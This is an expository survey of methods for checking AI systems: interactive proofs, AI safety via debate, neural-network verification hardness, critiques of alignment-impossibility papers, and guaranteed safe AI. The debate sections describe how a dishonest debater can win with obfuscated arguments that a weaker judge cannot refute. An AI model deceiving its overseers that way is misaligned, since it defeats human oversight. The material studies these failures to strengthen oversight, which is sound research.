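In *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023), Couillard, Czerner and colleagues built a program called blic that solves quantified formulas and proves its answers interactively. It is competitive with leading solvers on standard test problems, and checking its proofs takes negligible time. Blic relies on a kind of decision diagram that no modern SAT solver uses, so *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (2024) develops a similar protocol for another method, Davis–Putnam resolution.

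An untrusted machine could therefore, in principle, prove to a laptop that its plan is the shortest possible. But the machine would first have to establish this itself, which may take exponential time. Interactive proofs reduce only the checker's work. A heuristic planner usually finds a good plan without determining how much better the best plan is, so it has no result about optimality to prove. The checker also needs the world model and the goal written out as formulas, and no protocol of this kind covers the undecidable problems that arise when there is no deadline.

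### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed replacing the algebra with an opponent. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, argue about a question, and a judge with far less ability decides who won. Training rewards each system only for winning.

Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her total, and says that four of them are below 8 and three are between 8 and 15. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again challenges the second count. She claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob challenges the last. Alice now has to name 14 or 15 as a prime. If she says 15, the judge checks that 15 is 3 · 5 and rejects her claim. For the primes below 2^100, a hundred splits are enough, and the judge still tests a single number.

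Irving and colleagues show that debate can settle every PSPACE question in this sense. They express the question as a quantified formula. Alice chooses the values of the "there is" variables, Bob chooses those of the "for every" variables, and the judge evaluates the formula at the end. If the formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and otherwise Bob can win whatever she does.

The halving trick also works for a deterministic simulation. Alice states its state at the halfway point, Bob says which half contains the error, and after a hundred rounds they disagree about a single step out of 2^100. A judge could use this to check the conclusion of Christiano's simulated person if the state of the simulation was small enough to write down. The debaters would still have to know how the deliberation ended.

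Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the value of every gate in a logic circuit that computes the answer, and Bob points to a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and the values of that gate and its two inputs, which come to about 33 bits for a circuit with a billion gates.

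These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their results analogies because they do not expect practical systems to solve all of PSPACE. Their proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they consider an empirical question. In their small experiment, two agents competed by revealing pixels of handwritten digits to a classifier. With six pixels, this raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the result is limited evidence about arguments over complicated plans.

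### Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

A false claim can survive a debate when neither debater has enough computing power to locate the error. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a 600-digit number N is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. She divides the numbers from 2 to √N into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows N is not prime, so both know that one of the ten claims is false. But finding out which one would require factoring N, which neither can do. Bob has to guess which interval to challenge each time Alice subdivides, so Alice will probably win. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

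Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), but their debaters have to write out the complete argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues tried to keep the short recursive form in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Bob gives each of Alice's claims a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward that grows with the size of Bob's error. They continue with the chosen claim, and human judgement settles the last round.

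In the example, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and give each claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she cannot expect to gain by disputing any of these probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a limited multiple of Alice's computing power, Bob can always find probabilities that she cannot exploit by more than a small margin on average.

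The drawback is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by being unsure about many of their parts. An honest Alice is guaranteed to win only if she knows the answer to every claim her argument could lead to and the argument is *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some moderate number ρ. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

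Arguments in which every step must be right are much less stable. If Alice splits a billion-step calculation in half 30 times, both halves must be correct at each split, so ρ is 2. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected reward of only 1/ρ^31, about 5 · 10^−10. Keeping a dishonest Alice's gains below that raises the bound on Bob's work above 10^18 operations, although reading the whole calculation takes only a billion. The protocol therefore saves work for conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, but the theorem does not guarantee any saving for a long plan that fails if any one step fails.

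The guarantee also concerns the average over many questions. If training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers at least a fraction 1 − 5ε of them correctly, where ε depends on how often the two conditions fail. A system could meet this standard and still be wrong about the one question that decides the future. The guarantee does not show that training will reach this equilibrium, and *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the original proposal did not analyse the game in any detail. An earlier version of the main theorem was also wrong because of how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun, who later joined the project, found and fixed the error.

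### Verifying a trained network

Checking a policy means checking what it does for every possible input. Many neural networks consist of *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A typical verification question is whether any input within given limits makes the output break a given rule. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear and the question is easy to answer. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 such patterns.

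Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. One way to see why it is hard is to build logic out of ReLU units. For inputs of 0 or 1,

x and y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

x or y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

For each input x between 0 and 1, another unit can compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Deciding whether some input makes the output 1 and all these extra values 0 is then the same as solving SAT.

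Katz and colleagues' program Reluplex nevertheless verified several properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks for drones, each with 300 ReLU units and five inputs. One was that the network does not raise an alarm too readily when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Later tools have handled image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they checked a narrower property, that no tiny change to a particular picture changes its label.

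Many of the fast tools calculate a range for every unit and pass it on to the next layer. This method never certifies a network that breaks the rule, but it can fail to certify one that satisfies it. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a tool that uses only the two ranges calculates a range of −1 to 1.

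Transformers, the networks behind language models, can be still harder to verify. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin that verifying even simple properties of one idealized type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it can require exponential memory.

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose a checker could tell whether a program ever sends an email. To find out whether some program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P with its email disabled and then sends an email. The new program sends an email if and only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

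### Claims that nobody can verify alignment

Several recent papers use these results to argue that nobody can ever verify an advanced AI system's alignment. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility", the second of which is that verifying a policy's safety is coNP-complete, "even for non-zero error tolerances". To prove this, Yao turns any logical formula into a policy that acts unsafely on exactly those inputs for which the formula is false. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete.

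The proof works only if the tolerated error rate is below 2^−m, so that even one bad input among the 2^m possible inputs is too many. Yao suggests that society will demand an error rate of at most one in a billion and treats this as within the intractable range. But one in a billion is below 2^−m only if m, the number of variables, is at most 29, and a computer can then test all 537 million inputs. With more variables, the designer can establish such a rate with roughly 3 billion random tests.

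Random tests do not help against an opponent who looks for bad inputs, and Yao argues that a capable system will seek out such edge cases. The attacks on KataGo support that worry. This is a reason to demand safety on the worst input, but the hardness theorem is about how hard it is to verify the worst policy. A designer has to verify only her own system, though it must be safe on every input.

Yao's first main claim is that the set of safe policies has measure zero, so a random choice of the network's parameters would have zero probability of producing one. The proof defines a safety margin that changes continuously with the parameters, and calls a policy safe if its margin is at least ε. But continuity implies that if some policy's margin is strictly above ε, then so are the margins of all policies with nearly the same parameters, and together these policies have positive volume. Yao also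 reports a simulation in which 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. If the safe set had measure zero, the expected number would have been zero. Two of Yao's other theorems, about training paths and about learning from finite data, assume that the safe set has measure zero, so they are unsupported too.

Yao argues more generally that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, yet training for safety requires examples that only such a list could supply. By the same reasoning, no network could learn to recognize dogs, because nobody can list the rules for that either. Learning from examples leaves some cases unsettled, which is a reason to doubt perfect safety but not a logical contradiction.

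Agarwal (2026) makes a more careful case in *No Certificate for Alignment*, arguing that no verifier can be *sound* (it never certifies a misaligned system), *complete* (it never rejects an aligned one) and fast all at once. Agarwal gives two reasons, which are supposed to be independent. The first combines Katz's theorem with Rice's and holds for verifiers that must handle every system. However, Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context and finite precision fall outside Rice's theorem, which leaves NP-hardness as the relevant obstacle for them.

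The second reason is that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, so it will miss differences between systems on other inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 cannot distinguish a system with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, so it can read θ and compare it with 0.05. This check is sound, complete and very fast.

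Even a verifier limited to test inputs could try 0.05 and tell these two systems apart. Agarwal's lower bound rules this out because the boundary for alignment is fixed after the verifier has chosen its tests. The argument holds for outsiders who can only query a system and do not know where its behaviour might change. It does not apply to developers who can inspect the weights, so they face only the first of the two barriers. They could verify ReLU networks quickly if P equalled NP.

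*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) extends Agarwal's three-way conflict to finite environments, where checking some specifications is PSPACE-hard. It also claims that if P ≠ PSPACE, verifying some specifications takes at least exponential time. That does not follow, because P ≠ PSPACE rules out only polynomial-time verification.

Großmann uses Yao's and Agarwal's results to argue that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended conditions, but describes them as worst-case results that don't rule out guarantees for restricted systems and properties.

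### Systems designed to be checked

Those restricted systems provide the main reply to the impossibility claims. A designer can accept a verifier that misses some aligned systems, discard everything she cannot certify, and build a system with its proof in mind. Yao also lists three ways forward, one of which is to limit a system's abilities to what people can verify.

Suppose a huge network controls a robot's speed, and a limiter replaces any output above 2 metres per second with 2. Even if nobody can predict what the network will do, a one-line proof shows that the robot never receives a command above 2 metres per second, because the property is simple. No such limiter exists for the property "never writes anything harmful". Großmann reports that Ball and colleagues (2026) constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

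The most ambitious version of this approach is *guaranteed safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. It has three parts: a world model, a safety specification that says which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system will meet the specification, or violate it with at most a stated probability. An untrusted AI could search for both the policy and the proof. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the necessary tools.

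A small example shows how a short proof can cover an unlimited future. A robot works near a cliff. According to the world model, each step takes it one metre further from the edge with probability 2/3 and one metre closer with probability 1/3. Give each distance k a danger score of 2^−k, which is 1 at the edge. From distance k, the expected score after the next step is

2/3 · 2^−(k+1) + 1/3 · 2^−(k−1) = 2^−k

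The average score therefore never rises. If the robot reaches the edge with probability p, its average score is at least p, so p cannot exceed its starting score. If it starts 20 metres away, the probability that it ever falls is at most 2^−20, about one in a million. Finding a suitable score can be very difficult for a complicated system, but here the checker only has to verify one line of algebra.

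A proof like this establishes less than a solution to the original planning problem would. It limits the probability of harm but does not show that the policy achieves anything good. A robot that never moves would be even safer, yet it would achieve nothing. For a formal goal about the whole world, the designer would have a bound on the probability of the disasters she specified, but she would still depend on heuristics for everything else she wanted.

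Critics mainly doubt the world model. Großmann objects that the guarantee depends on an accurate model, which is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment. If the wind near the cliff makes steps in both directions equally likely, the robot will eventually reach the edge with probability 1, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Großmann also points out that small risks add up at large scale. If a million such robots start 20 metres from the edge, the bound allows about one to fall. A proof about each robot separately does not cover how they affect one another. If they push each other, the model's probabilities no longer apply, and the designer needs a new model and proof for the whole group.
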